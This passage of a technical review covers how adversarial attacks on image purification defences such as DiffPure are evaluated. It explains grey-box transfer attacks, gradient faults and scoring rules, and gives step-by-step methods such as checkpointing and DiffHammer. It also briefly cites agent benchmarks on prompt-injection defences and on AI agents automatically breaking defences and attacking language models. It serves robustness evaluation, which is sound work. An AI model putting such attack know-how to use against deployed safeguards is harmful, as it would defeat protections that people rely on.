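Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, provide evidence for both sides. They put eight purifiers in front of the same classifier, an ordinary ResNet-50 without adversarial training, and attacked 500 ImageNet-style photographs with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They first ran PGD on the classifier alone. For the second attack they used a stand-in purifier:

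1. The attacker takes a fast diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps and places it in front of the classifier.

2. The attacker runs 40 PGD steps against this combination, averaging gradients over five random runs per step.

3. The attacker sends the finished images to the real system without having seen its purifier, queried it or received any feedback from it.

The table gives the percentage of images that each system got wrong. The last five purifiers use diffusion models.

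| Purifier in the real system | No attack | PGD on the classifier alone | Attack through the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 100.0 | 87.6 |
| Mean filter | 13.0 | 31.4 | 94.2 |
| Gaussian noise and smoothing | 11.0 | 32.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG compression | 10.6 | 19.4 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6 | 24.8 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 58.0 |
| DCDefense | 4.4 | 6.0 | 69.6 |
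| SSNI | 2.2 | 6.2 | 91.2 |

The objection holds for an attacker who ignores the purifier. DiffPure got 6.0% of the attacked images wrong, barely more than the 4.8% it got wrong without an attack. A white-box test would greatly understate the protection for a system that faces only such attackers.

However, the protection depends on the attacker not suspecting a purifier. The stand-in attack succeeded on an average of 79.5% of images across the eight purifiers. It succeeded on 87.6% when there was no purifier, so an attacker who is unsure loses little by assuming that there is one. With a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on at least 97% of images for every purifier.

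The attacker does need a suitable stand-in. When Wang and colleagues used a mean filter instead of a diffusion model, the attack succeeded on only 7.4% of images defended by DiffPure. The diffusion stand-in worked against filters, compression and other diffusion models. Its noise level matched that of four of the five diffusion purifiers, which may have helped, but MimicDiffusion used a different noise level and still failed on 80.8% of images.

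A more serious limit is that the attacker always had an exact copy of the classifier. Wang and colleagues argue that a shared classifier does not guarantee success, and the failure of the mean filter as a stand-in for the purifier supports them. But they did not test an attacker who has to guess both the classifier and the purifier. Their experiments without purifiers suggest that the classifier matters a lot. PGD images made with ResNet-50 at the same budget fooled three other ordinary classifiers only 2.8% of the time on average, and the best of six attacks designed to carry over between classifiers reached 14.3%. Keeping the classifier secret may therefore protect a system better than keeping the purifier secret.

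The choice of images also affects the figures. Wang and colleagues state that every system classified the images correctly before the attack, but their results include error rates of 2% to 13% on unattacked images, and these errors count as successes for the attacker. Subtracting them still leaves an attack success rate of nearly 59% against DiffPure. The figures also leave out images that the classifier gets wrong by itself, so they aren't directly comparable with robust accuracy on a full test set.

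A grey-box result is useful if the tester labels it as one and reports a white-box result next to it. The gap between the two shows roughly how much of the protection depends on secrecy. In the web-page tests of *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, a defence that adds random noise kept 39.6% accuracy against attackers who were unaware of it and 12.1% against attackers who knew about it.

### When adaptive attacks fail

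Some defences hold up against adaptive attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences that protect AI agents from malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Of five defences that almost completely stopped a fixed set of attacks, four failed against adaptive attacks and one held up. When an attack on an image purifier fails, it is hard to tell whether the defence is strong or the attack was faulty.

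*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) includes both cases. It tests purifiers that compress an image and decompress it again, in the hope that the attack is lost along the way. JPEG does this with fixed rules. Newer methods use neural networks, and some of these fill in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, to make the result look like a real photograph. Räber and colleagues call this property realism. One method, CRDR, has a setting that controls how realistic the output is.

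The table gives the percentage accuracy of an ImageNet classifier behind three such purifiers, with a budget of 4/255 and ten PGD steps. Hyperprior is a neural method that aims to keep its output close to the original rather than to make it realistic.

| Attack | Hyperprior | JPEG | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 70.3 | 61.7 |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 48.8 | 65.7 | 59.8 |
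| PGD with the purifier's own gradient (smoothed for JPEG) | 78.8 | 8.7 | 35.9 |
| PGD with the identity as substitute | 10.9 | 18.7 | 56.4 |
| PGD with the gradient of a network trained to imitate the purifier | 1.0 | 5.2 | 47.6 |

Hyperprior gives almost no protection, since accuracy falls to 1.0% when the attacker uses the gradient of an imitation. An attack using Hyperprior's own gradient fails to show this, leaving accuracy as high as without any attack. For CRDR, the true gradient works better than either substitute, as expected if the gradient is sound. Räber and colleagues also attacked CRDR with gradients from a different realism setting, which lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 34.5%.

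Ten steps were too few, though. On 5,000 images, CRDR's accuracy was 36.1% after ten steps, 23.3% after 50, 20.8% after 100, 19.9% after 200 and 19.2% after 400. Accuracy had nearly levelled off by then, so more steps of the same attack would probably reduce it only slightly. The longer runs used only CRDR's own gradient, and a long attack of another kind might reduce accuracy further.

Realism seems to help. After 400 steps, CRDR kept 7.7% accuracy at its low-realism setting and 19.2% at its high-realism setting. The low setting also has lower clean accuracy (46.1%, compared with 62.0%), but this doesn't explain the whole difference, because the high setting preserved 31% of its clean accuracy and the low setting only 17%.

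Räber and colleagues conclude that the robustness of realistic compression does not come from misleading gradients, but their evidence shows only that greater realism does not make the gradients more misleading. They measured how unevenly the loss varies around an attacked image, since gradients are unreliable when the loss is jagged. The standard deviation was 0.05 for the classifier alone, 0.33 with CRDR at low realism and 0.32 at high realism. CRDR at either setting makes the loss about six times as uneven, so attacks that follow the gradient probably still miss some changes to the image that would fool the classifier. When Räber and colleagues added CRDR to eleven classifiers that were already robust, accuracy fell for all of them. Croce and colleagues' purifiers had also failed to help robust classifiers.

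### How to recognise a failed attack

Several cheap checks can show that an attack has missed weaknesses:

- Raise the budget. With a large enough change any classifier must fail, so accuracy should fall towards zero. At 16/255 and 400 steps, CRDR's accuracy was 1.3%, while Hyperprior's was still 77.8%.

- Add steps until accuracy stops falling. If the tester stops while the curve is still going down, the result says more about the tester's patience than about the defence.

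- Compare attackers with different knowledge. A white-box attacker can always run the grey-box attack too, so knowing more can never make the best attack weaker. For Hyperprior, PGD on the classifier alone did far more damage than PGD through the whole system, which shows that the second attack was broken.

- Replace the gradient with random numbers. If the attack works equally well, the gradient contained no useful information. Räber and colleagues did this with Hyperprior, and accuracy stayed at about 79%.

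- Try an attack that uses only the final label, like RayS. It needs many queries, but it does not depend on gradients or confidence scores.

Hyperprior fails the first, third and fourth of these checks, while CRDR passes the first and third, so CRDR's 19.2% is much more believable than Hyperprior's 78.8%. The 19.2% is still an upper bound. The checks can also miss a gradient that is only partly wrong, in which case the attack appears to work but is weaker than it should be.

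The tester also needs more than one kind of attack. In the study by Croce and colleagues, the most effective attack differed between defences, so no single attack would have produced all nine corrections.

### Automated attacks

Designing a separate attack for each defence takes an expert's time, which is one reason developers rely on standard attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could design these attacks instead. They gave each agent the code of a defence and 1,000 images, and counted the defence as broken if its accuracy on the agent's altered images was less than half its accuracy on the original images. The benchmark contains 24 simplified defences from a self-study course and 51 implementations of published ones.

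An agent based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences but only 6 of the 51 real ones. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent broke 13 simplified defences and 11 real ones. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports higher rates for several agents combined, 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the real ones.

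A defence can survive an automated attack for reasons unrelated to robustness. Of the 51 real defences, the Claude 3.7 agent got 31 to run in a usable form, obtained a gradient for 22, completed a one-step attack on 13 and broke 11 with PGD. It never found a correct fix when a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, a problem that purifiers often cause. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version did not have.

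A successful automated attack is still informative, and developers can afford to try one before they publish, since the attacks cost less than four dollars per defence in these experiments. The success rates are now dated, because both versions of the benchmark are from 2025. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised new white-box algorithms for attacking language models, and these algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents did significantly worse without access to the earlier methods.

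## How do faulty gradients make a purifier look robust?

An attack on the whole defended system still needs a gradient that runs through the purifier. For a diffusion purifier, computing this gradient takes a lot of memory, so testers long relied on approximations. If an approximation points in the wrong direction, the attack fails and the purifier looks robust. Lee and Kim showed in 2023 that this had happened to DiffPure and several other purifiers. Later work found errors even in attacks that were supposed to use exact gradients.

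### Why the gradient needs so much memory

Backpropagation computes gradients by running the network forwards, storing the output of every layer, and then working backwards through the layers with the chain rule. DiffPure runs its network 100 times on a CIFAR-10 image. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) points out that this produces a chain of thousands of layers, and that memory use grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps.

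Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 GB of GPU memory for CIFAR-10, and 10 for ImageNet. They also estimate that an attack with 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT samples takes almost ten days on one GPU if each purification needs 30 network passes.

Testers have four ways around the memory problem:

| Method | What the attacker differentiates | Where the error comes from |
|---|---|---|
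| BPDA | The classifier, with a simple function in place of the purifier | The purifier's response to small changes is missing |
| Adjoint method | A continuous-time version of the purifier, solved backwards | The numerical solver is inexact |
| Surrogate process | A purifier with fewer, larger steps | The gradient belongs to a slightly different purifier |
| Checkpointing | The real purifier, one step at a time | None in principle, but programming faults are common |

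### BPDA

By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker wants is

∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL, with u = g(x)

Here ∇ᵤL is the classifier's gradient at the purified image u. J is the purifier's Jacobian, which lists how much each output value changes with each input value. BPDA usually replaces J with the identity, as if the purifier passed every small change through unchanged.

A purifier is meant to remove small changes, so its Jacobian should be far from the identity even where g(x) stays close to x. An attacker who uses BPDA may therefore waste much of the budget on changes that the purifier removes.

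Du and colleagues compared BPDA with a full-gradient PGD attack using the same 510 CIFAR-10 images, classifier and ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. DiffPure's accuracy was 86.1% under BPDA and 41.8% under the full-gradient attack. Both evaluations averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications, so the scoring rule does not explain the difference.

### The adjoint method

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method in their original tests of DiffPure. The method treats denoising as a differential equation, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image follows a second differential equation. A solver starts from the purified image and the gradient there, and runs both equations back to the noisy image. It recomputes the intermediate images instead of storing them, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

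The gradient would be exact if the solver took infinitely small steps. With finite steps, the rebuilt images can drift from those the purifier produced, and the gradient is then computed along a different path from the one the image took.

Lee and Kim measured the effect of faulty gradients on a version of DiffPure with ten deterministic denoising steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. Accuracy under attack was 70.47% with the adjoint method and 35.96% with exact gradients. The defence, attack and budget were the same, so the gradient accounts for the whole 34.5-point difference.

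The adjoint method also made SODEF, the defence that adds a layer designed to settle on stable values, look more robust than it was. The classifier alone had 53.69% robust accuracy. With SODEF, robust accuracy was 57.76% when the gradients came from the adjoint method, but only 49.28%, about four points below the classifier alone, when they came from ordinary backpropagation.

### The surrogate process

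Lee and Kim proposed attacking a shorter purifier instead. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. They kept DiffPure's noise level but made each step five times as large, which reduced the number of steps from 100 to 20 and made ordinary backpropagation possible. The attacker alters the image until it defeats the short purifier, then sends it to the real one.

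The gradient is exact for the short surrogate purifier but only approximate for the real one, and the approximation gets worse as the surrogate gets shorter. DiffPure's measured accuracy rose from 46.84% with a 20-step surrogate to 50.12% with ten steps and 62.93% with four.

A more complicated purifier has many possible surrogates, and the choice affects its measured accuracy. Lee and Kim built a purifier that adds and removes noise eight times, then attacked it through six surrogates. Its accuracy ranged from 55.8% to 62.7%, and they correctly reported the lowest figure.

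### The 2023 re-evaluation

Lee and Kim used these better gradients to retest published defences. The table gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that compares the image with the original input during denoising to keep the two similar. DISCO uses a network to estimate each pixel's clean colour.

| Defence | Earlier gradient | Accuracy with it | New gradient | Accuracy with it |
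|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.38 | Surrogate | 46.84 |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59 | Surrogate | 24.06 |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.91 | Full | 33.48 |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.18 | Full | 0.00 |

For DiffPure, the attacks differ only in the gradient. The BPDA attacks ran for 100 steps and the new PGD attacks for 200, which may explain a little of the drop for GDMP and ADP. The ADP result is close to the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues had found independently.

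Poor gradients can also lead developers to build worse defences. GDMP's comparison with the input is called guidance, and it can use either of two measures of similarity: the mean squared error (MSE) or the structural similarity index (SSIM). Lee and Kim tested both, as well as GDMP without guidance:

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under PGD with surrogate gradients |
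|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 75.2 | 38.4 |
| MSE | 90.0 | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| SSIM | 93.8 | 74.0 | 6.9 |

A developer who relied on BPDA would choose SSIM, because it appears to raise clean accuracy by six points and lower robustness by only about one. Measured with the better attack, the drop in robustness is more than 31 points. Guidance keeps the output close to the input, so it may also preserve any attack the input contains.

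### Why PGD did better than AutoAttack

AutoAttack had been the usual test for DiffPure, but in Lee and Kim's experiments it was a weaker attack than PGD with EOT. Both attacks averaged 20 gradients per step. DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD, while ADP kept 59.53% and 33.48%. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the gaps were smaller, at about two points for DiffPure and six for ADP.

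Lee and Kim note that AutoAttack may not suit randomised defences, but they did not isolate the cause. Their PGD attack ran for twice as many steps, which may have helped. Experiments by Du and colleagues suggest that which altered image the attack keeps matters more. A random purifier sometimes produces a wrong label because of one unlucky draw of noise. An attack that keeps the first image to get a wrong label may therefore keep a weak one, which the classifier may well get right when the purifier runs again with fresh noise. In an example that Du and colleagues plot, the loss at the first wrong label was much lower than later in the attack.

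Du and colleagues instead saved the altered image with the highest loss. With this rule, AutoAttack's version of PGD, which sets its step sizes automatically, reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 42.75%. Plain PGD with the same number of steps reduced it to 41.76%, so the automatic step sizes were not the problem. Lee and Kim also found that PGD's advantage grew when the purifier added more noise, as one would expect if chance successes were weakening AutoAttack.

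### How checkpointing works

Checkpointing saves memory by doing part of the computation twice. Kang and colleagues introduced it to attacks on diffusion purifiers. In the form used by Du and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. Purify the image as usual, but do not keep the outputs of the network's layers. At every step, save only the current image xₜ and the random noise zₜ.

2. Classify the purified image x₀ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to x₀.

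3. Go back to the image saved just before the last step. Repeat that single step with the same noise, and this time keep the layer outputs.

4. Carry the gradient back across the step with the chain rule:

   ∂L/∂xₜ = ∂L/∂xₜ₋₁ · ∂D(xₜ, zₜ)/∂xₜ

   where D is one denoising step.

5. Delete the layer outputs, move to the next earlier image, and continue until the gradient reaches the noisy image from which denoising started.

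6. For DiffPure, multiply the result by √α, because the purifier scaled the input by that factor when it added noise.

The computer never holds the layer outputs of more than one step. The saved images need far less memory, since a hundred CIFAR-10 images take up little more than a megabyte. Du and colleagues tested the method on an energy-based purifier with 1,500 steps. Memory use stayed constant however many steps they ran, and the computation took about twice as long as ordinary backpropagation, which ran out of memory beyond 150 steps.

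Checkpointing is still slow. Du and colleagues needed 18 minutes per image to attack DiffPure with it, compared with about 4 minutes for the surrogate process and 23 for the adjoint method on the same hardware. Kassis and colleagues saved time by purifying many copies of an image at once. They averaged the gradient over 128 random runs in 53 seconds, about 41 times as fast as computing the runs one after another.

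### Faults in supposedly exact gradients

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the repeated steps match the original ones. Kassis and colleagues found problems in all the earlier implementations that they examined:

- **Rounded times.** The denoising network needs to know the current time, which tells it how much noise to expect. With a widely used solver library, the first run and the repeated steps can round the time differently, and the differences accumulate. At DiffPure's usual noise level, the resulting error was as large as the gradient itself.

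- **Missing paths.** In a guided purifier such as GDMP, the original input affects every denoising step. Earlier code followed its influence through the noisy starting image but ignored its influence through the guidance. The error was many times the size of the correct gradient.

- **Mixed step sizes.** The code of DiffHammer, an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, purified the image in small steps but computed gradients as if the steps had been twice as large. This error, too, was about as large as the gradient.

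- **Too few random runs.** Most attacks average 10 to 20 runs. The average still varied noticeably at that number and became stable only at about 64.

Kassis and colleagues measured each of these errors on a single CIFAR-10 image, so the sizes are only examples. They also inferred that several earlier attacks probably had the rounding fault, based on the library those attacks used.

Correcting the gradients greatly lowered measured accuracy. Under an earlier checkpointing attack by Liu and colleagues, DiffPure's accuracy was 62.11% when each finished adversarial image was purified once. Kassis and colleagues reduced this to 48.05%. They used only ten attack steps but 128 random runs per step, so some of the drop may come from the extra runs. They also repeated a stricter test by Liu and colleagues, in which the defence fails on an image if any of 20 purifications leads to a wrong label. On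 that test, the corrected gradients lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 56.25% to 30.86% and GDMP's from 40.97% to 10.55%.

A good approximate gradient can still be almost as effective as an exact one, and much more effective than an "exact" gradient with a programming fault. Lee and Kim's surrogate had already brought DiffPure down to 46.84%, slightly below the 48.05% that Kassis and colleagues reached with exact gradients. In a direct comparison with majority voting, the surrogate left 43.75% of images correct and the exact gradient 39.45%, a difference of 11 images out of 256.

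### What the DiffBreak theorem proves

According to a theorem by Kassis and colleagues, an attacker who follows the full gradient steers the diffusion purifier itself towards images that the classifier gets wrong. This contradicts the way defenders often treated the purifier, which was as a fixed filter that turns any input back into a natural image, so that an attacker could at best get a perturbation through it.

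Let Q(x) be the probability of a wrong label, averaged over the purifier's random noise. It can be written as

Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong label | x₀) · p(path | x) d(path)

where a path is the sequence of images from the noisy one to the purified image x₀. The first factor depends only on where the path ends. The attacker's input x can therefore change Q only through the second factor, by making some paths more likely and others less so. The proof then shows that averaging the attack gradient over many random runs gives an estimate of Q's gradient. Following it makes paths that end in a wrong label more likely.

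The proof assumes that the system is smooth enough to swap the order of the derivative and the average, that the gradients are exact, and that the attacker averages enough runs. The attack changes only the input and leaves the denoising network's weights fixed, although Kassis and colleagues figuratively describe it as changing the weights.

The theorem does not quantify how far an attacker can shift the purifier's output within a given budget, so it does not imply that robust accuracy is low. Its reasoning would also apply to a purifier that turned every image into the same grey square, even though the gradient would then be zero and the attack would achieve nothing. The theorem undermines the idea of a fixed filter, but the evidence that diffusion purifiers are weak comes from the experiments.

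### Purifiers that follow gradients themselves

Some purifiers improve an image by moving it step by step in the direction that lowers a function E, which might measure how unnatural the image looks:

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − s · ∇E(zₖ)

Differentiating this step requires the second derivatives of E, because the step's Jacobian is I − s · ∇²E(zₖ), where s is the step size. PyTorch, a standard neural network library, does not track these derivatives by default. If the tester forgets to turn tracking on, the second term disappears and the Jacobian becomes the identity, so the supposed full-gradient attack is no better than BPDA.

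Wesego and Rooshenas found this mistake in the evaluation of CLIPure, a purifier based on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The two versions of CLIPure had reported accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Restoring the second derivatives reduced both to 0.0%. Averaging over more random runs cannot fix this mistake, because the same term is missing from every run.

Other purifiers with an inner loop seem to do better. The approximate gradients in Wesego and Rooshenas's main tests cover only one step of the loop. When they attacked through the entire loop, TARO fell from 88.3% to 71.1%, but AAOpt stayed about the same, at 85.5%. This stricter test used AutoAttack, which has done poorly against other random purifiers, so a full-gradient PGD attack might lower both figures further.

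MimicDiffusion is an extreme case because it generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The input can affect the output only through the guidance gradient, so an attack that omits second derivatives gets no useful signal. Its developers reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues included the missing derivatives and measured 2.73%.

This drop reflects both better gradients and a stricter scoring rule. Kassis and colleagues counted an image as correct only if all 128 random purifications were classified correctly. When the most common label decided instead, accuracy was 25.78%. For the other 74.22% of images, at most half of the purifications can have led to the right label, so a single random purification would have scored at most 25.78 + 74.22/2, or about 63%. By this rough estimate, better gradients account for at least 30 of the 90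 points, and probably many more. The stand-in attack of Wang and colleagues, which needs no gradient through the real purifier, also defeated MimicDiffusion on most images.

Even an exact gradient can be useless for attacking an energy-based purifier. Du and colleagues studied one that takes 1,500 small steps to lower an energy function, adding noise at each step. The original network was piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Each step's exact Jacobian is therefore the identity, which makes a full-gradient attack the same as BPDA.

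To get a useful gradient, Du and colleagues trained a version of the network with smooth curves in place of the straight-line pieces. Its accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under the full-gradient attack. They compare the 6.08% with the 54.90% that the purifier's developers had reported for the original network. The fair comparison is with the 49.80%, because both figures come from the smooth version. The original network is probably weak too, since it has the same structure, but the experiment does not prove it. A simple test would be to run the original network on the images that fooled the smooth version.

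### Do attacks designed for diffusion purifiers help?

Researchers disagree about whether a correct gradient is enough. Kang and colleagues argue that a gradient can shrink to nothing or grow out of control across thousands of layers. Their attack, DiffAttack, therefore adds a second goal, which is to push each image produced while the purifier adds noise away from the matching image produced while it removes noise. This gives the attacker a signal from the middle of purification as well as from its end. They report that DiffAttack lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points compared with earlier attacks.

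DiffHammer assumes that an attack on a given image can succeed on only some of the purifier's random paths, and that gradients from the other paths mislead the attacker. It therefore concentrates on the paths where the attack can succeed.

Kassis and colleagues rebuilt both attacks with corrected gradients and compared them with AutoAttack using the same gradients. The table gives the remaining accuracy, in percent, on 256 CIFAR-10 images. "All ten" counts an image as correct only if all ten random purifications lead to the right label, and "majority" uses the most common label.

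| Attack | DiffPure, all ten | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, all ten | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, full gradient | 17.2 | 39.5 | 7.0 | 16.8 |
| DiffAttack | 15.6 | 39.5 | 3.9 | 14.5 |
| DiffHammer | 10.2 | 38.3 | 7.8 | 25.4 |

Kassis and colleagues conclude that the special attacks offer no advantage and can do harm. They attribute the differences in the "all ten" columns to chance. That is doubtful for DiffHammer, which broke 18 more images than AutoAttack on DiffPure. On GDMP, however, it broke 22 fewer under majority voting. DiffAttack was slightly better than AutoAttack on GDMP but clearly worse in one ImageNet test, where it left 42.2% of images correctly classified, compared with 32.8% for AutoAttack.

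The special attacks may have helped mainly by compensating for poor gradients. DiffAttack's original lead over AutoAttack on DiffPure was almost 24 points, but Nie and colleagues had run AutoAttack with the adjoint method. With corrected gradients and majority voting, the lead disappeared. Du and colleagues also found DiffAttack much weaker than a full-gradient attack. Scored over 50 purifications, DiffPure's accuracy was 61.57% under DiffAttack and 42.75% under the full-gradient attack. But their version of DiffAttack still used adjoint gradients, so this comparison is little evidence about the value of its extra goal.

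A tester should first run the standard attack with correct gradients. Adding a special attack can only tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy, provided the tester counts an image as broken when either attack succeeds.

### How a reader can check the gradients

Contradictions between published results sometimes reveal a faulty gradient. A coarse approximation should not beat an exact gradient by a wide margin, yet Lee and Kim's surrogate attack left DiffPure's robust accuracy 15 points lower than Liu and colleagues' checkpointing attack did, although the latter was meant to use exact gradients. The surrogate result came first, so readers could have suspected the checkpointing code before anyone found its errors.

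The usual checks for a failed attack, such as adding steps and raising the perturbation budget, can also expose a faulty gradient. If the purifier is random, the tester should also add EOT samples until accuracy stops changing. In Du and colleagues' example, the loss levelled off after about 20 steps, whereas Kassis and colleagues needed about 64 EOT samples for a stable gradient. An evaluation with hundreds of steps and only a few samples may therefore have more steps than it needs and too few samples for a stable gradient.

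Researchers who report a new attack should explain how they verified its gradient. They can shorten the purifier until ordinary backpropagation fits into memory, fix the random noise and compare the attack's gradient with the one from ordinary backpropagation. Du and colleagues found agreement to within about one part in a million. Kassis and colleagues checked that every repeated step reproduced the saved image exactly. These checks are not enough for a purifier with an inner loop, because the two computations being compared may omit the same second derivatives. The tester can instead change the input very slightly, run the purifier again with the same noise and see whether the loss changes by the amount the gradient predicts.

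An attack without gradients is a useful last check. If it breaks more images than the gradient attack, the gradient is probably faulty, but breaking fewer is little evidence either way. Lee and Kim's own purifier kept 89.4% accuracy under AutoAttack's random search, almost the same as its clean accuracy of 90.2%, but only 55.8% under PGD with EOT.

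## How should a purifier that gives random outputs be scored?

DiffPure draws fresh noise every time it runs, so the same attacked image can get the right label on one run and a wrong one on the next. The tester needs a rule for combining these results into one score, even when the attack is strong and its gradients are correct. When Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack against DiffPure on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 17.19% under one rule and 39.45% under another.

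### The scoring rules

Suppose a tester purifies each of S attacked images N times. Let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if the i-th purification of image j leads to a wrong label, and 0 otherwise. Let 1[...] be 1 if the statement in brackets is true, and 0 otherwise.

| Score | Formula | Deployment it fits |
|---|---|---|
| One purification | 1 − (1/S) Σⱼ A₁ⱼ | The attacker gets one try |
| Average | 1 − (1/NS) Σⱼ Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ | The attacker gets one try |
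| Worst-of-N | 1 − (1/S) Σⱼ maxᵢ Aᵢⱼ | The attacker can submit an image N times and needs one success |
| Majority vote | 1 − (1/S) Σⱼ 1[most common label of image j is wrong] | The system purifies every input N times and takes a vote |
| Expected classifier | 1 − (1/S) Σⱼ 1[highest class in F(xⱼ) is wrong] | The system averages the classifier's outputs over many purifications |

In the last row, F(x) = E[f(g(x))] is the average output of the classifier f over the random draws of the purifier g. Du and colleagues recommend this score and approximate it with 50 purifications. It resembles a vote in which more confident outputs count for more.

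The rules can disagree enormously about the same image. Let q be the probability that a single purification of the image leads to a wrong label. If the draws are independent, at least one of N purifications fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. More than half of K purifications fail with probability

Σ over k > K/2 of C(K, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)ᴷ⁻ᵏ

where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k purifications out of K.

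| One purification fails | At least one of ten fails | A majority of eleven fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | almost never |
| 10% | 65% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 97% | 7.8% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 75% |

Retries always help the attacker. A vote helps the defender only on images that the purifier usually gets right, and hurts the defender on the others.

Purifying each image once is enough to estimate accuracy if the attacker has only one try, because lucky and unlucky draws even out over hundreds of images. Kassis and colleagues call such a test statistically invalid, which goes too far in that case. But a single purification does not show how the failures are spread across images. An accuracy of 40% could mean that 40% of the images are always classified correctly, or that every image is classified correctly 40% of the time. If the attacker had ten tries at each image, accuracy would still be 40%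 in the first case but about 0.01% in the second.

### When the attacker can try again

Someone who wants to get past a login check needs to succeed only once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a laboratory that lets people in by face recognition and allows five attempts. Kassis and colleagues add that spam and phishing filters often set no limit on attempts. An image with a 1% chance of fooling such a filter on each try has a 95% chance of getting through within 300 tries.

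Wang, Fu and colleagues, who developed the DiffHammer attack, measured the average and worst-of-ten accuracy of DiffPure and the guided diffusion purifier GDMP on 512 CIFAR-10 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | DiffPure, average | DiffPure, worst-of-ten | GDMP, average | GDMP, worst-of-ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98 | 76.56 | 93.26 | 83.79 |
| PGD | 52.73 | 31.05 | 49.41 | 36.91 |
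| DiffHammer | 42.54 | 22.66 | 41.64 | 27.54 |

(*DiffBreak* reprints the two worst-of-ten figures for PGD with the purifiers swapped.)

DiffPure's accuracy falls 14 points under the worst-of-ten rule even without an attack. If every image had the same 9% chance of failure, only 39% would be classified correctly after all ten purifications. The actual figure is almost twice as high because the failures are concentrated in a minority of difficult images.

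A worst-of-N result should be compared with a clean accuracy measured in the same way. Kassis and colleagues report a worst-of-N accuracy of 17.19% under attack, but they measured their clean accuracy of 89.06% with one purification per image. They argue that an honest user submits a picture once while an attacker retries. This is true of many systems, but the 72-point drop then combines the effect of the perturbation with the effect of the retries.

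The scoring rule also affects the ranking. Under both attacks in the table, DiffPure scores slightly higher than GDMP on average but lower under worst-of-ten. These experiments used the faulty gradient code described earlier. With corrected gradients, GDMP does worse than DiffPure under both rules.

Adding a random purifier can also remove an advantage of an ordinary classifier, which gives the same answer every time an attacker submits the same input. Wang, Fu and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier with 60.0% robust accuracy. Under the strongest of their attacks, average accuracy was about 52% and worst-of-ten accuracy was about 35%. A comparison based on one try would have missed most of this loss, which comes from the retries.

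How many purifications does a tester need? Wang, Fu and colleagues proved that an unbiased estimate of accuracy against M tries exists only if the tester purifies each image at least M times. With N purifications, of which n fail, the best unbiased estimate for that image is

C(N − M, n) / C(N, n)

This is the probability that M purifications picked at random from the N include no failures. If one of 20 purifications fails, the estimate for ten tries is 10/20, or 50%. With fewer than M purifications, the usual estimate is too optimistic on average. For example, if each purification has a 10% chance of failing and the tester runs only one per image, the estimated accuracy will average 90%, but only 35% of such images survive ten tries. In the face-recognition example, Wang, Fu and colleagues found that estimates of the five-try risk stabilised at about five purifications.

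### How DiffHammer chooses its targets

The best perturbation also depends on the rule. An attacker has to break more than half of the purifications to win a vote, but with retries only needs to break a few of them reliably.

To find random draws that a single perturbation can break together, DiffHammer does the following at every step:

1. Purify the current image ten times and compute the loss and the classifier's gradient for each result.

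2. Estimate which change to the purified images would break as many of the ten as possible.

3. Give each purification a weight according to how likely that change is to break it.

4. Combine the ten classifier gradients with these weights, and carry the result back through only one representative purification.

The last step saves most of the computation, since the attacker differentiates through one purification instead of ten.

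Wang, Fu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about ordinary EOT. Suppose the random draws fall into two groups, each with its own best perturbation. If these perturbations are far enough apart, a perturbation that maximises the average loss does less damage than one aimed at a single group. The theorem does not establish how often real purifiers meet these conditions. In the corrected tests by Kassis and colleagues, DiffHammer had a clear lead over AutoAttack on DiffPure only under the all-ten rule, as one would expect of an attack that does not target some of the draws. It had no such lead on GDMP.

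### Failures during the attack and afterwards

Kassis and colleagues report 17.19% for DiffPure under a test that is stricter than the name "worst-of-ten" suggests. They purified the image ten times at each of up to 100 attack steps and stopped as soon as one purification failed, so an image could face 1,000 random draws. If each of those draws had a 1% chance of failing, the image would almost certainly count as broken, although an attacker who submitted it ten times would succeed less than 10% of the time.

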